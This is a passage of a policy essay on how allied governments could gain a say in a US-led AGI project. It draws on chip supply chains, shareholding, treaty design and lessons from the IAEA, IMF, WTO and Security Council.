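Foreign shareholders would have little protection against the US government. It can review and block foreign investments that give control of an American company, and some smaller ones that give a board seat or access to sensitive technology. It can also force foreign owners to sell their stakes. In 2020 a Chinese company sold the dating app Grindr after American officials objected to its ownership.

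Owning shares also doesn't guarantee access to the product. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two new models, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. Anthropic suspended both models worldwide within hours. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) thought foreign customers might turn to models from their own countries, but that Europe had no real answer. Bercea recounts from the filing that, earlier in the year, the US Department of War had suggested it could legally compel Anthropic to lift its limits on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

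Bostrom would reply that foreigners would have even less under a US government project or in a company that sold no shares to the public. He would also let governments add treaties to his model. This is a good defence of the model's financial side, since a country that owned 1% of a very profitable company could spend the gains on its own citizens. But such a shareholding compensates a state for having no say and does little to help it gain one.

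Anthropic's structure suggests how a company could give foreign governments real power without giving them a claim on its profits. The founders' share and the trust's share carry no such claim, but together they control the company. An AI company could issue a similar share to a group of allied governments, with a veto over deploying its most capable models. Governments call this a golden share, and the United States took one in US Steel in 2025 when it allowed a Japanese company to buy the firm. An American AI company and the US government would both have to agree to this, so the allies would need to offer something in return.

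### The countries that supply the chips

Some non-US states can offer access to chips. American companies design most of the leading AI chips but depend on several other countries to make them.

| Country | Main contribution | American alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuit patterns | None |
| Germany | Zeiss mirrors and Trumpf lasers for ASML's machines | None |
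| Japan | Light-sensitive coatings, silicon wafers and specialised tools | Partial |
| South Korea | Most of the fast memory that AI chips need | Micron, which makes much of its memory in Asia |
| Taiwan | Manufacture and packaging of most leading AI chips | Plants in Arizona, for part of the work |

Forethought lists ways these countries could put pressure on the United States to share control of AGI. They could refuse to supply chips or lithography machines, or threaten to supply China instead. They could also offer to put American buyers first in line, expand production, and sell the most advanced chips only to the joint project. These offers may be as valuable as the threats, because a US-led project would need far more chips than anyone now makes.

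How quickly withholding supplies took effect would vary greatly by product. If Taiwan stopped shipping finished chips, American companies would run short within months. If the Netherlands stopped exporting chipmaking machines, chip plants could keep using the ones they had, but would eventually need spare parts and servicing. In either case, chips already installed in American data centres would keep working.

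Forethought expects governments to consider extreme measures once they believe AGI is close, because they would fear losing all their power. But by then the United States might already have the chips it needed. The suppliers' position is probably strongest a few years earlier, when the United States still has to build most of its data centres but other governments may not yet be alarmed enough to act.

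### How much the United States still depends on them

American production has started to weaken Taiwan's position. The Taiwanese company TSMC began large-scale production in Arizona in late 2024, and a year later Nvidia showed the first wafer for its Blackwell AI chips made there. The wafers still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory. The packaging company Amkor planned to start production at an Arizona plant in early 2028, and South Korea's SK Hynix planned to open a memory packaging plant in Indiana the same year. On these schedules, the United States could make some of its leading AI chips in late 2026 but still relied on Asia to finish many of them.

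New American factories reduce dependence on Taiwan much more than on Europe. Every plant that makes such chips in Arizona needs ASML's machines, so each new one adds to demand for Dutch and German equipment. Japan is also likely to remain important, because American plants use Japanese materials.

A supplier that cut off the United States would do itself serious harm. TSMC earns about three-quarters of its revenue from North American customers, and Taiwan depends on American support against China. ASML gets the light sources for its most advanced machines from a subsidiary in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate by blocking those exports. The United States has already used such pressure successfully. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan tightened other controls on chipmaking equipment after American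 lobbying.

Export restrictions also push customers to look for other suppliers over the longer term. In 2019 Japan restricted exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and displays. South Korean manufacturers kept producing, and their government paid for domestic substitutes. A Dutch embargo would be much harder to get around, but it would give the United States a strong reason to try.

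China's controls on rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets, provide better evidence that suppliers have leverage. China restricted exports in 2025, and in November it and the United States suspended several of their newest trade restrictions for a year, including a US rule that would have extended export controls to many more Chinese companies. Supply pressure can therefore change American policy. But unlike Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the European suppliers, China does not rely on the United States for its defence.

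Forethought answers that the threats may not have to be very credible, because the project would require little of Washington, which would still control most of what happens. That is plausible for a plan that gives the United States 52% of the votes, but much less plausible if the suppliers want the power to stop an American training run.

### Turning chips into votes

Control of a stage in the supply chain resembles a veto over future chips. Another country's vote can outweigh that of the Netherlands, but nobody else can supply ASML's machines if the Dutch refuse. The Netherlands could therefore restrict supply without Japan's help, but it needs allies because the United States could otherwise direct all its retaliation at one country. South Korea is in a weaker position because Micron could meet part of the demand for memory.

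Like a formal veto, this kind can stop things but cannot by itself produce a safety standard or an inspection. Its best use is probably to obtain votes that can. But economic importance will not win a country votes if its presence is diplomatically awkward. Forethought gives founding seats to four of the suppliers but not to Taiwan, the most important one, because leaving it out might make China more willing to take part. Taiwan could apply to join later, but it would have almost no voting power.

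Suppliers should also be wary of a treaty that obliges them to sell chips or machines to the project for decades, because they would give up their main source of pressure on the day they joined. They could instead make the supply commitment expire at the same time as the founding votes. The United States would then need their agreement again, and they could threaten to withhold supplies while renegotiating.

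Shareholdings complicate this strategy. According to Anthropic, TSMC's investment arm and six other companies together bought about $26 billion of its non-voting shares alongside the public offering. An embargo on American AI companies would now reduce the value of TSMC's investment as well as its sales. Bostrom would welcome this incentive to avoid an embargo, since he wants owners to have a stake in peace. But it also gives Taiwan's largest company another reason to lobby against a confrontation when the Taiwanese government is trying to bargain.

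### Negotiating as a bloc

Forethought recommends that a small group of democracies form a coalition and then approach the United States together. European governments did something similar over Intelsat in 1964. A common position would stop Washington from offering each country a slightly better deal to leave the coalition, and a small group could agree on one quickly.

Such a bloc would need to form before the treaty exists. Voting together can help small states a good deal in an organisation like the IMF, but in MacAskill's project the bloc could gain only by changing the draft treaty. The United States would need five of the eight other founders to pass a major decision and none to pass an ordinary one. Those numbers would stay the same if the eight promised always to vote the way at least five of them wanted, and to vote no if they split four to four.

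The coalition's obvious weakness is that its members want different things. Four of the eight allies share intelligence with the United States, while Germany and the Netherlands have to consider the rest of the EU. Washington could also offer one member early access to the best US models to win it over. The coalition could partly address this by agreeing on a few demands that matter to every member, such as the founders' consent and an expiry date for the votes, and leaving everything else open.

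### Building AI without the United States

A bloc bargains better if it has an alternative to a deal. Forethought suggests that non-US democracies could threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker that was set up to compete with American companies. They could also buy as many AI chips as possible and offer to use them only in an international project.

The voting rules in such a laboratory could be far better for its members. For example, the eight allies in MacAskill's plan could run one with votes in proportion to the size of their economies in 2025, and take ordinary decisions by simple majority.

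| Member | Vote share | Banzhaf power |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 24% | 27.5% |
| Japan | 21% | 21.7% |
| Britain | 19% | 19.3% |
| Canada | 11% | 10.2% |
| South Korea | 9% | 7.8% |
| Australia | 9% | 7.8% |
| Netherlands | 6% | 4.5% |
| New Zealand | 1% | 1.2% |

Every member would have some power, roughly in line with its votes. If important decisions needed two-thirds of the votes, no country could block one alone, but any two of the three largest could do so together. If the United States joined under the same formula, it would have about 60% of the votes, and the other eight members would have no power over ordinary decisions.

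However, they would have power over a laboratory a long way behind the leaders. According to Bercea, Anthropic alone has committed to spend about $901 billion, mostly on computing, under contracts that run as late as 2036. Spread over ten years, that is about $90 billion a year, or 0.4% of the eight countries' combined economic output. They could afford this, but it is far more than governments have so far proposed. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four or five large AI computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and compared the plan to CERN.

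Even with enough money, the laboratory would probably need American-designed chips, and the US government decides whether Nvidia may export them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited sales even to some EU members, though the Trump administration withdrew it in May. The eight could respond by restricting exports of chipmaking machines, so each side could slow the other down. The eight would also need time to catch up. Airbus was founded in 1970 and did not deliver more aircraft in a year than Boeing until 2003.

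Forethought acknowledges the problem of time, and says non-US democracies could build up their own AI capabilities if AGI takes longer to arrive. It suggests they could then threaten to cut corners on safety, race faster or sell their models to China. These would be strange threats from governments that wanted a joint project to make AI safer, because carrying them out would increase the danger they hoped to avoid, and Washington would know it. An offer to contribute chips, money and researchers to a shared project would be less dramatic, but the coalition could follow through on it.

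### A treaty on access to markets

The same countries could cooperate without building a frontier model. Forethought mentions that they could threaten to close their markets to American AI products. A treaty could turn this threat into a standing rule that no company may sell a model in any member country until the members' inspectors have tested it. The members could adopt the standard by a two-thirds vote, with no American veto, and each could enforce it through its own courts and regulators. None of the US-led designs would let them do both.

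If companies stayed away, the members' businesses would have to use weaker models while American and Chinese competitors used the best ones, and the member that suffered most would be tempted to leave. But losing eight rich markets at once would hurt companies too, so many would probably accept the tests, especially if the EU as a whole took part. All the members would have to use the same standard, since companies are more likely to comply with one set of tests than with eight.

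Such a treaty could keep an unsafe product out of German hospitals or Japanese banks, but it could not stop an American laboratory from training a dangerous model or using it for its own research. Members worried about those risks would still need an agreement with the United States. They would at least enter the negotiations with trained inspectors, a working set of tests and a market they had shown they were willing to close.

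## Who is admitted and who sits on the board

A laboratory or a set of safety tests shared by eight allies would still leave out most of the world's governments. Proposals for a global AI body differ sharply on which states to admit. Forethought would start a joint AI project with nine founders, while WAICO is open to every state. States that are admitted may still have little influence, because most organisations leave day-to-day decisions to a board that includes only some members.

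### A few founders or every state

One argument for starting with a small group of states is speed, and the history of the IAEA supports it. Twelve governments began negotiating the agency's statute in Washington in February 1956 and had a draft by the summer. Eighty-six states then met in New York for five weeks and approved the article on the board without changing how seats were allocated, as Mayhew (2026) recounts in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*.

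Eleven of the twelve drafters got seats on the first board without having to win an election. The twelfth, Belgium, was one of four uranium producers that would take turns in two of the seats that needed no election. African and Middle Eastern states asked the New York conference to guarantee them a second elected seat, and it refused. One reason a small group can agree quickly is that it can settle matters at the expense of countries outside it.

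Secrecy is a stronger reason to keep a joint AI project small, but how strong depends on what the project has to protect. Suppose spies have a 20% chance of penetrating any one member government. If all nine founders know a training method, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them leaks it, and that chance rises with every new member. Forethought proposes protecting the model weights differently, by encrypting them, splitting them among the founders and requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree to decrypt them. Spies would then have to penetrate six of the nine governments, which has about a 0.3% chance of happening. Under the same two-thirds rule, adding members would make the weights safer. This works only while the weights stay encrypted, and Forethought is not sure that the scheme is technically feasible.

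The arguments for admitting many states are that it makes the body more legitimate and that states left out have more reason to build rival AI. Similar concerns led the IAEA's founders to include an adversary of the United States. The United States first worked on a draft of the agency's statute with seven other countries, but the twelve countries that finished it included the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia.

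A regulator probably needs wide membership from the start, since it cannot inspect data centres in countries that have not joined. A small founding group is easier to justify for a joint project, as long as the treaty sets out how others can join later and what they will get.

### Forethought's nine founders

The nine founders are the United States, its four partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and four countries essential to making AI chips. Five Eyes already has arrangements for sharing secrets. New Zealand qualifies despite having no significant part in developing AI, while France does not, despite having a leading AI company and nuclear weapons. The European Union could join later, even though two of its members would already be founders. Forethought offers the four chip countries as examples, so France could reasonably argue for a place.

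China is not a founder because Forethought presumes that the United States would refuse. The draft treaty invites China as a later member, along with Taiwan, which Forethought calls "Chinese Taipei" and kept off the founders' list for China's sake. There is a precedent in the WTO, which China joined in December 2001 and Taiwan joined in January 2002 as a customs territory. China can evidently tolerate Taiwan as a fellow member of an economic body. It would find Taiwan much harder to accept as a founder, because founders can vote to exclude applicants, which would give Taiwan a say in whether China got in.

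The incentive for China is small, since its share of the free equity for countries in good standing would be about 0.9%.

The draft has four tiers, and the differences between them go well beyond votes.

| | Founder | Later member | Non-member in good standing | Any other country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts towards the founders' consent | Yes | No | No | No |
| Holds part of the model weights and has access to kill switches | Yes | No | No | No |
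| Can host the project's data centres | Yes | No | No | No |
| Can buy the most advanced chips | Yes | Yes | Not promised | No |
| Can buy access to released models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Receives a share of the profits | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the project cost $1 trillion, the 1% threshold for a seat on the board of governors would be $10 billion. The equity set aside for later buyers would be enough for at most 25 such seats. The draft does not specify whether several countries could pool their shares to reach 1%. A country below that threshold would have votes but could not cast them, because it would have no seat on the board.

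### The Atomic Energy Agency's board

Every member of the IAEA has one vote in its General Conference, which meets once a year. A 35-member Board of Governors runs the agency between those meetings, and each board member has one vote. Under the IAEA's statute, each outgoing board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. The statute also divides the world into eight regions, and the board adds the most advanced member from each region that has none of the ten, which brings the number of designated members to 13. The General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms, mostly from fixed regional quotas, and they cannot be re-elected to the same kind of seat for the following term.

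The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* require a two-thirds majority to approve the budget, appoint the Director General, reopen a decision within four months or change the board's own rules. The board decides other matters, including whether a state has broken its commitments, by a simple majority of those voting yes or no. In June 2025 it found Iran in breach by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, although Russia and China voted against.

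Abstentions can decide an appointment. In March 2009 the Japanese diplomat Yukiya Amano fell one vote short of the two-thirds he needed to become Director General of the IAEA, according to Electricity Forum's *IAEA fails to elect new head*. He won in July with 23 votes, which was enough because one member abstained and only 34 votes counted.

The IAEA's General Conference approved a larger board in 1999, but the change has not taken effect. It would give more members the chance to serve, which the IAEA describes as its purpose, but it would also strengthen the designated members as a group.

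| | Present board | Board approved in 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Designated members | 13 of 35 (37%) | 18 of 43 (42%) |
| Elected members | 22 | 25 |
| Elected members whose support the designated ones need for a simple majority | 5 | 4 |
| Designated members whose support the elected ones need for two-thirds | 2 | 4 |

These figures assume everyone votes. The designated members rarely act as a bloc, since they include the United States, Russia and China, but they share an interest in keeping their seats. Iran has complained of the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of technically advanced states. Britain and the United States have defended the present arrangements and argued that the 1999 amendment is the proper way to change them.

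That defence is weak, because the amendment may never take effect. Two-thirds of the agency's members must accept it, and as new states joined, the number required rose from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025. By 2025, 68 had accepted it. Only eight did so after 2017, and at that pace the remaining 52 would take until the 2070s. The General Conference must also approve a list that places every member in a region, with 90% of those voting in favour. Arab states have opposed putting Israel in the Middle Eastern group, and no list has been adopted.

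Until a list exists, each regional group decides whom to accept, and a member that belongs to no group cannot stand for election. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, had no group for three decades. Just before the 2025 General Conference, it announced that it would run against the Philippines for a Far East seat, and the Far East group then agreed to admit it. Twelve other members still had no group in September 2026, according to Mayhew.

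Informal promises have also failed. Some of the twelve drafters understood that Africa and the Middle East would get one of three elected seats not tied to a region. Nobody wrote this into the statute, and in 1957 the General Conference did not elect Morocco, the group's candidate. By 1962 it had not elected any country from sub-Saharan Africa. The board had invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend without a vote, which some members called "second-class membership". An amendment that took effect in 1963 guaranteed Africa and the Middle East three elected seats.

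An AI body that reserved seats for the "most advanced" states would also face a dispute over what that phrase means. In the 1990s an IAEA group largely agreed on criteria for nuclear technology but not on how to weight them. For AI, a measure based on computing power would favour the United States, while one that counted chipmaking would help the Netherlands and Taiwan. Naming the states, as Forethought does, avoids this dispute but lets them keep their seats after they lose their advantage. The IAEA's early seats for uranium producers no longer exist, and a chip supplier whose seat depended on a criterion could lose it in the same way.

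### Sharing a director at the IMF

Every IMF member is represented on the Executive Board, but most share a director with other countries. The board has 25 directors, each elected by a single country or a group of countries, according to the IMF. A director elected by a group has all the votes of the countries in it, and under the amended agreement these votes "shall be cast as a unit" (IMF (2010)).

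A minority within a group can therefore have its votes counted for a position it opposes. In 2015 Canada shared a director with Ireland and ten Caribbean states, and had 64,430 of the group's 90,684 votes, or 71%, according to the IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power*. If the director followed the majority of those votes, Canada would always decide how the director voted. If Ireland and all ten Caribbean states opposed a proposal that Canada supported, their 26,254 votes would still count in favour of it, which would hurt their cause more than having no votes at all.

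The Nordic and Baltic countries also share a director, but none of them has a majority of the group's votes. The table uses their 2015 votes and assumes that the group decides its position by a weighted majority.

| Member | Share of the group's votes | Banzhaf power in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 28.8% | 34.3% |
| Denmark | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Norway | 22.9% | 25.0% |
| Finland | 15.6% | 4.6% |
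| Lithuania, Latvia, Iceland and Estonia, each | 2.0% to 3.0% | 2.8% |

Estonia has more power in the Nordic-Baltic group than Ireland has in Canada's group, although Ireland has about eight times as many votes as Estonia. Denmark and Norway can outvote Sweden and Finland with the help of any two of the four smallest members. In practice, the eight Nordic-Baltic countries rotate the director's post and try to agree on a common position, which protects the smaller ones better than their calculated voting power alone would. A small state should prefer a group of countries of similar size, even if a larger partner would bring more votes.

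Ireland could join another group at the next election of directors, but that is a slow remedy for losing one vote. The Global Environment Facility has a better rule, which lets a council member cast the votes of each country in the group separately and so represent a divided group accurately.

Extra board seats do not bring extra votes. In 2024 the IMF added a third director for sub-Saharan Africa, so 45 countries now share three directors instead of two, according to Business Today NG's *IMF expands executive board to 25*. Each director now represents 15 countries on average, down from more than 22, and should have more time for each. But all of Africa, with 18% of the world's people, still has only 6.5% of the votes, as *Ivory Coast Gains Key IMF Seat as Sub-Saharan Africa Expands Influence* reports. Even this modest change needed 85% of the votes, so it could not pass without American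 consent.

### Board seats for companies and charities

Gavi, a partnership founded in 2000 to get vaccines to poorer countries, also gives votes to organisations that are not states. Forethought lists five board seats for donor governments, five for developing countries, and one each for civil society, the vaccine industry and research institutes. The board has also had seats, missing from Forethought's list, for the World Health Organization, UNICEF, the World Bank, the Gates Foundation and independent experts. Governments have held fewer than half of the votes. The board tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by majority, so if the donors and the developing countries disagreed, the other members would settle the matter.

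This suits an organisation that needs manufacturers to supply vaccines and charities to help deliver them. An AI body would need companies too, because they know most about the models. But a regulator that gave votes to the companies it inspected would have a conflict of interest. Most of the leading AI companies are also American, so their seats could add to American influence. Forethought keeps companies off its project's board to make the project more legitimate and acceptable to governments. Civil society seats are easier to justify. They could help countries that lack their own expertise, provided that the groups did not all come from rich countries.

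### How a selective AI club fared

Governments have already tried a selective club for AI. Fourteen countries and the European Union launched the Global Partnership on AI in June 2020, with a commitment to human rights and democratic values. China was never a member. The partnership had 29 members by the end of 2022, and in July 2024 it merged with the AI work of the OECD, which had hosted its secretariat from the start. The combined partnership had 44 member countries, six of them from outside the OECD, including India, Brazil and Senegal.

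The partnership was quick to set up and soon grew. Founders had no special rights, so later members joined on the same terms, and the merger gave countries outside the OECD the same standing as those inside it. But the partnership produced research and advice and could not bind anyone. Its founders gave up little by admitting others, whereas founders who controlled AGI would give up a great deal. Its record therefore does not show that a small group would agree faster on a difficult decision, or that it would later admit more members.

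Panke, Polat and Hohlstein (2022) surveyed about 1,000 delegates and found that organisations with consensus rules received lower ratings for problem-solving. Delegates to regional organisations rated their organisations as more legitimate and better at solving problems than delegates to global ones did. Organisations with independent secretariats received higher ratings for problem-solving, and those that gave access to non-state groups received higher ratings for legitimacy.

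This is limited evidence against the idea that a small club must trade legitimacy for speed, because the delegates were judging organisations that their own countries belonged to, and nobody asked the countries left out. Some regional organisations are also large, such as the African Union, which has 55 members. Forethought's nine founders are spread over four continents, so the results for regional bodies may not apply to them. The finding on consensus could also reflect reverse causation, if governments insist on consensus for the problems that are hardest to solve.

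### What to ask for without a founder's seat

A country that cannot be a founder of Forethought's project should first try to change whose votes count on major decisions. Suppose these decisions required two-thirds of all countries on the board, instead of two-thirds of the founders, and ten later members brought the board to 19. Thirteen countries would then have to agree, so any seven could block a decision, even if all seven were later members. The United States might accept this rule more readily if it took effect only after some years.

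Countries that cannot afford $10 billion should ask for the right to pool their investments for a shared seat, and for a director who can cast their votes separately. Intelsat allowed small users from the same region to share a governor from 1973. If the board has regional groups, the treaty should place each country in one on the day it joins, so that neighbours cannot keep it out of a group as they did Kazakhstan. Countries should ask for these terms before ratification, because they will have little left to bargain with once they have signed. Later members of Intelsat had their combined quotas capped at 17%.

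The founders would give up much less by letting countries without a board seat propose agenda items or attend meetings. Any member of the IAEA can ask for an item to go on the board's provisional agenda, whether or not it has a seat, and the board can invite non-members to attend. Under similar rules in an AI body, a country with no vote could ask the board to discuss a dangerous training run, although the board could still remove the item. Hofmann, Andreska and colleagues (2023), in *Porous organizational boundaries and associated states*, criticise the habit of treating states with this sort of partial membership as passive recipients of an organisation's rules.

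A government should also compare joining Forethought's project with staying outside in good standing, which requires no investment. By staying out, it would mainly give up the promise that it can buy advanced chips, since a later member's vote has so little influence. If it could secure those chips through a separate agreement, it might do better to wait until the founders offered it a vote large enough to affect decisions.

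## Whether formal votes decide what happens

A government could hold out for a large share of the votes in an organisation that hardly ever votes. The IMF and World Bank boards and the WTO usually decide by consensus. Powerful members also use informal influence, meaning anything other than votes, such as contacts with the staff, money, side deals and threats to leave. Some scholars think this influence matters more than the voting rules do. Others reply that the rules still affect consensus decisions, because members know how a vote would end.

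### American influence at the IMF

The United States has about 16.5% of the IMF's votes, too few to pass or block an ordinary loan on its own. Randall Stone argues in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (2008) that the United States can still take control when it cares enough. IMF staff normally design loans with little interference, but the United States steps in when an important ally urgently needs money. The other large members tolerate this, provided it doesn't happen too often, because it keeps the United States committed to the IMF.

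IMF staff negotiate a loan's terms with the borrowing government, and the Executive Board cannot amend them afterwards, so a member that wants to change the terms has to do so before the board meets. Most directors know too little about the talks to try. IMF officials told Stone that directors never saw the negotiators' instructions or their reports on the talks, because a director might tell the borrower the minimum terms the IMF would accept. But the American director routinely questioned the heads of missions to Latin America before and after their trips, and senior US Treasury officials were closely involved in the talks with Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and South Korea. The secrecy therefore gave the United States an advantage over everyone else on the board, even though it seemed to protect the staff's independence.

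Stone tested this account on 96 countries with IMF programmes between 1992 and 2002. He counted how many of 19 kinds of condition, such as limits on public borrowing, applied to a country at each review. He used American foreign aid to measure how much a borrower mattered to Washington. Among financially vulnerable countries with capable governments, an increase of one standard deviation in American aid went with about a third fewer kinds of condition. Borrowers under less financial pressure showed no such reduction. Stone argues that governments save their requests for Washington's help for emergencies.

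Stone's result might arise because the United States gives more aid to countries that need fewer conditions. But he controlled for wealth and administrative capacity, and it is not clear why such a difference in need would matter only in a crisis. His result does depend on using aid to measure closeness to the United States. Voting with the United States at the UN, another common measure, made no clear difference to a country's conditions.

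The United States also has a selfish reason for restraint. Stone points out in *Controlling Institutions* that the IMF can respond to foreign financial crises faster and with more resources than constitutional limits usually allow the US government. The United States would lose this advantage if it drove the other members away.

### Consensus among unequal traders

The 1947 text of GATT provided for votes and never used the word "consensus", according to *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005). GATT's members came to decide by consensus anyway, and the WTO's founding agreement still provides for a vote when consensus fails.

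Steinberg (2002), in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, calls the use of consensus in trade talks "organized hypocrisy". Members start a round on fairly equal terms, but the binding obligations are settled at the end, through bargaining in which the large markets count for most. Consensus lets the large traders respect the equality of states while mostly getting their way. They also learn what the others want, which helps them set the agenda.

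The clearest case is the creation of the WTO, which Steinberg recounts in *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations* (2009). Under GATT, each member had to offer every other member its lowest tariffs. Developing countries could therefore keep their own markets fairly closed and still benefit when rich countries cut tariffs for one another. By the 1980s the rich countries also wanted rules on services and intellectual property, and most developing countries had refused several of the agreements on offer.

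In 1991 the European Community and the United States agreed on a plan they at first called "the power play". Both would leave the 1947 GATT and sign a new agreement with the same substance, GATT 1994, as part of a single package with all the other WTO agreements. They would then owe their lowest tariffs only to countries that accepted the whole package. A country that refused the package could keep its equal vote in the old GATT but would lose guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets.

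*Power Politics in the WTO* (2003), by Focus on the Global South, describes similar pressure inside the new organisation. It argues that developing countries endorsed unfair rules because they feared the consequences of displeasing powerful countries. This is a campaign group's account, but it agrees with Steinberg's on the main point.

Consensus later worked against the large traders. In the Doha Round, which began in 2001, developing countries took joint positions on several issues at once, so it was hard to draw one of them away with a concession on a single issue. They blocked many European and American proposals but could not get their own adopted.

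Steinberg also argued that Europe and the United States could not repeat the move of 1991. By 2009 Europe had separate trade agreements with about 40 countries and the United States with 15, and those countries would keep their market access whatever happened to the WTO. The agreements have protected that access less than he expected. In 2025 the United States raised tariffs even on partners in such agreements, including South Korea and Australia.

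The United States could try the same thing in a joint AI project. If four allied founders blocked an amendment, the United States could leave, set up a nearly identical project and admit only governments that accepted the change. Allies would be somewhat safer if they had separate agreements on chips and model access that stayed in force after the project ended.

### What a seat on the Security Council is worth

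Payments for votes are evidence that votes are more than a formality. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) looks for such payments to the ten elected members of the UN Security Council. These members serve short terms, so the paper can compare a country's aid before, during and after its time on the Council. American aid rose by 59% when a country joined, and UN aid rose by 8%.

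The timing of the increase closely matched each country's election and departure. It was also larger in years with major diplomatic events, when a vote should have been worth more. Kuziemko and Werker identified those years by counting *New York Times* stories about the Council, as Marginal Revolution's *Bribery at the UN* (2006) explains. The extra UN aid seems to have come mainly through UNICEF, the UN children's agency, where the United States has long had considerable influence.

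Later studies by Axel Dreher and colleagues found the same pattern at the large lenders. *Do Domestic Politics Shape US Influence in the World Bank?* reports that the World Bank approved more loans for elected Council members, that this effect faded when their terms ended, and that elected members were also more likely to take part in IMF programmes. Zimbabwe's experience suggests how the pressure works. *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations*, by Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, reports that Zimbabwe reversed its position on Iraq in the Council in 1992 after facing the threat of new IMF loan conditions.

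The aid studies don't measure how many votes the money changed, and a donor might also be paying for information or help with drafting. But a country's wealth and alliances rarely change just as it joins the Council, so the seat itself is the most likely reason for the extra aid. The seat apparently raised an elected member's American aid by more than half, although such a member has only 1.7% of the Banzhaf power in the Council.

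In MacAskill's project, the United States could offer early access to models in exchange for the votes of the five allies it needed for a major decision, and the other members might never notice the deal. The treaty could require founders to disclose such deals before a vote.

### Why staff lean towards the strongest member

Malis and colleagues offer an explanation of informal influence that doesn't depend on secret instructions. Their 2026 model has a strong member, many weaker members and a staff that proposes projects. Each project has some development value, which the weaker members care about, and some political value to the strong member. A project needs a simple majority to pass, and the strong member's share of the votes, α, is always less than half.

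If the strong member supports a project, it needs (1 − 2α)/(2 − 2α) of the other members' votes to pass. If the strong member opposes the project, it needs 1/(2 − 2α) of them.

| Strong member's share | Support needed from the others if it is in favour | Support needed from the others if it is against |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 16% | 40% | 60% |
| 30% | 29% | 71% |
| 45% | 9% | 91% |

In the model, the staff only want their projects approved. They propose a project if its chance of approval is at least (c + ρ)/(ψ + ρ), where c is the cost of preparing it, ρ is the damage to their reputation from a rejection and ψ is what they gain from an approval. A project that the strong member likes needs fewer other votes, so the staff will propose it even if it looks mediocre, while one that the strong member dislikes has to look much better. The staff therefore act as if they shared the strong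 member's political aims.

Staff expertise limits this bias. When the staff can judge projects accurately, the weaker members rely on their reports and tend to agree with one another, so the staff need the strong member's votes less. If the staff knew a project's value exactly, and the weaker members had no private interests in it, the staff would apply the same standard to every project, whatever the strong member's vote share.

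How members split the cost also matters. When the strong member pays a larger share, the others approve projects more readily and the staff propose more of them, including some that the strong member dislikes.

Either side can also leave. As the strong member's share of the votes approaches half, it gets whatever it wants, and the others no longer gain enough from the staff's knowledge to justify joining. Harry Dexter White, the chief American negotiator at Bretton Woods, similarly worried that making votes strictly proportional to money would "destroy the truly international character of the Fund". The strong member may leave if the staff become too expert, because it then gets too few of the projects it wanted.

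Up to a point, weaker members can gain by giving the strong member more votes, because a staff with little expertise might otherwise propose almost nothing for fear of rejection.

The model fits several known patterns, but Malis and colleagues illustrate it with numbers they chose and do not test it on new data. They leave out vote trading, which the Security Council studies suggest is important. They also acknowledge that Copelovitch and Powers have recently challenged the accepted view of how much powerful states influence these organisations.

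### The votes behind a consensus

Those who think formal voting rules still matter point to how a chair decides that members agree. Malis and colleagues quote Dennis and Robert Leech, who describe an informal tally of the weighted votes on each side during World Bank debates. The IMF's rules require the chair to find "the sense of the meeting", which means a position that would win if the directors voted. Forethought also cites Zamora's observation that organisations with weighted votes operate with the most consensus, though he attributed this partly to their narrow tasks and capable staff.

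The United States sometimes loses votes on ordinary loans. Between January 1977 and April 1978, it voted against 10 of more than 500 loans at the international lenders and abstained on 17, and all 27 went ahead. From 1992 to 1996 it opposed more than 100 development bank loans on environmental grounds, and the boards approved nearly all of them. In 2025 the IFC approved up to $250 million for a solar materials plant in Oman over an American objection. Some of these votes may have been gestures to satisfy Congress, so they do not prove that the United States lost when it was trying hard to win. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that it informally controls every decision.

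Forster, Honig and Kentikelenis (2025), as summarised by Malis and colleagues, studied directors' comments in 3,111 IMF board discussions of developing countries. Comments from the five most powerful members tended to follow those members' own trade and aid interests, even when the board decided by consensus. The researchers concluded that formal and informal influence complement each other.

The best way to separate the effect of votes from that of other sources of power is to find cases where one changed and the other did not. The Security Council studies come close to this, because a newly elected member gains a vote but no new army or wealth, and donors treat it better until it loses the vote. The WTO is closer to a case where the voting rule stayed the same and other sources of power changed. Members decided by consensus both in 1991 and during the Doha Round, but the large traders prevailed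 only while they could credibly threaten to leave the old agreement.

Stone's results also point to informal influence. The US share of IMF votes was roughly constant from 1992 to 2002, yet American influence varied greatly from one borrower to another. A borrower's own quota, which determines most of its votes, had no detectable effect on the conditions on its loans. The quota result is weaker evidence than it seems, because most borrowers have so few votes that a somewhat larger quota would hardly help them.

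None of these studies compares decisions before and after votes were redistributed among the same members, which would be the most direct test. The American share of votes at the IMF and World Bank has fallen steadily since 1950. Malis and colleagues explain why it might have, but they do not measure whether loans to American allies became less generous as a result. On the available evidence, a vote is worth most when a powerful state needs it and cannot easily get what it wants elsewhere.

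### What allies could learn about the models

In MacAskill's project, a contracted company, probably an American one, would train the models, test them and write the reports that members would rely on when voting. Comsat had a similar position in Intelsat, but the other members could at least check its work by seeing whether telephone calls went through.

The company would want its work approved, like the staff in the 2026 model. It would have to satisfy the United States and five allies on major decisions but only the United States on ordinary ones, so on those it would have no reason to consider what Japan or Germany thought.

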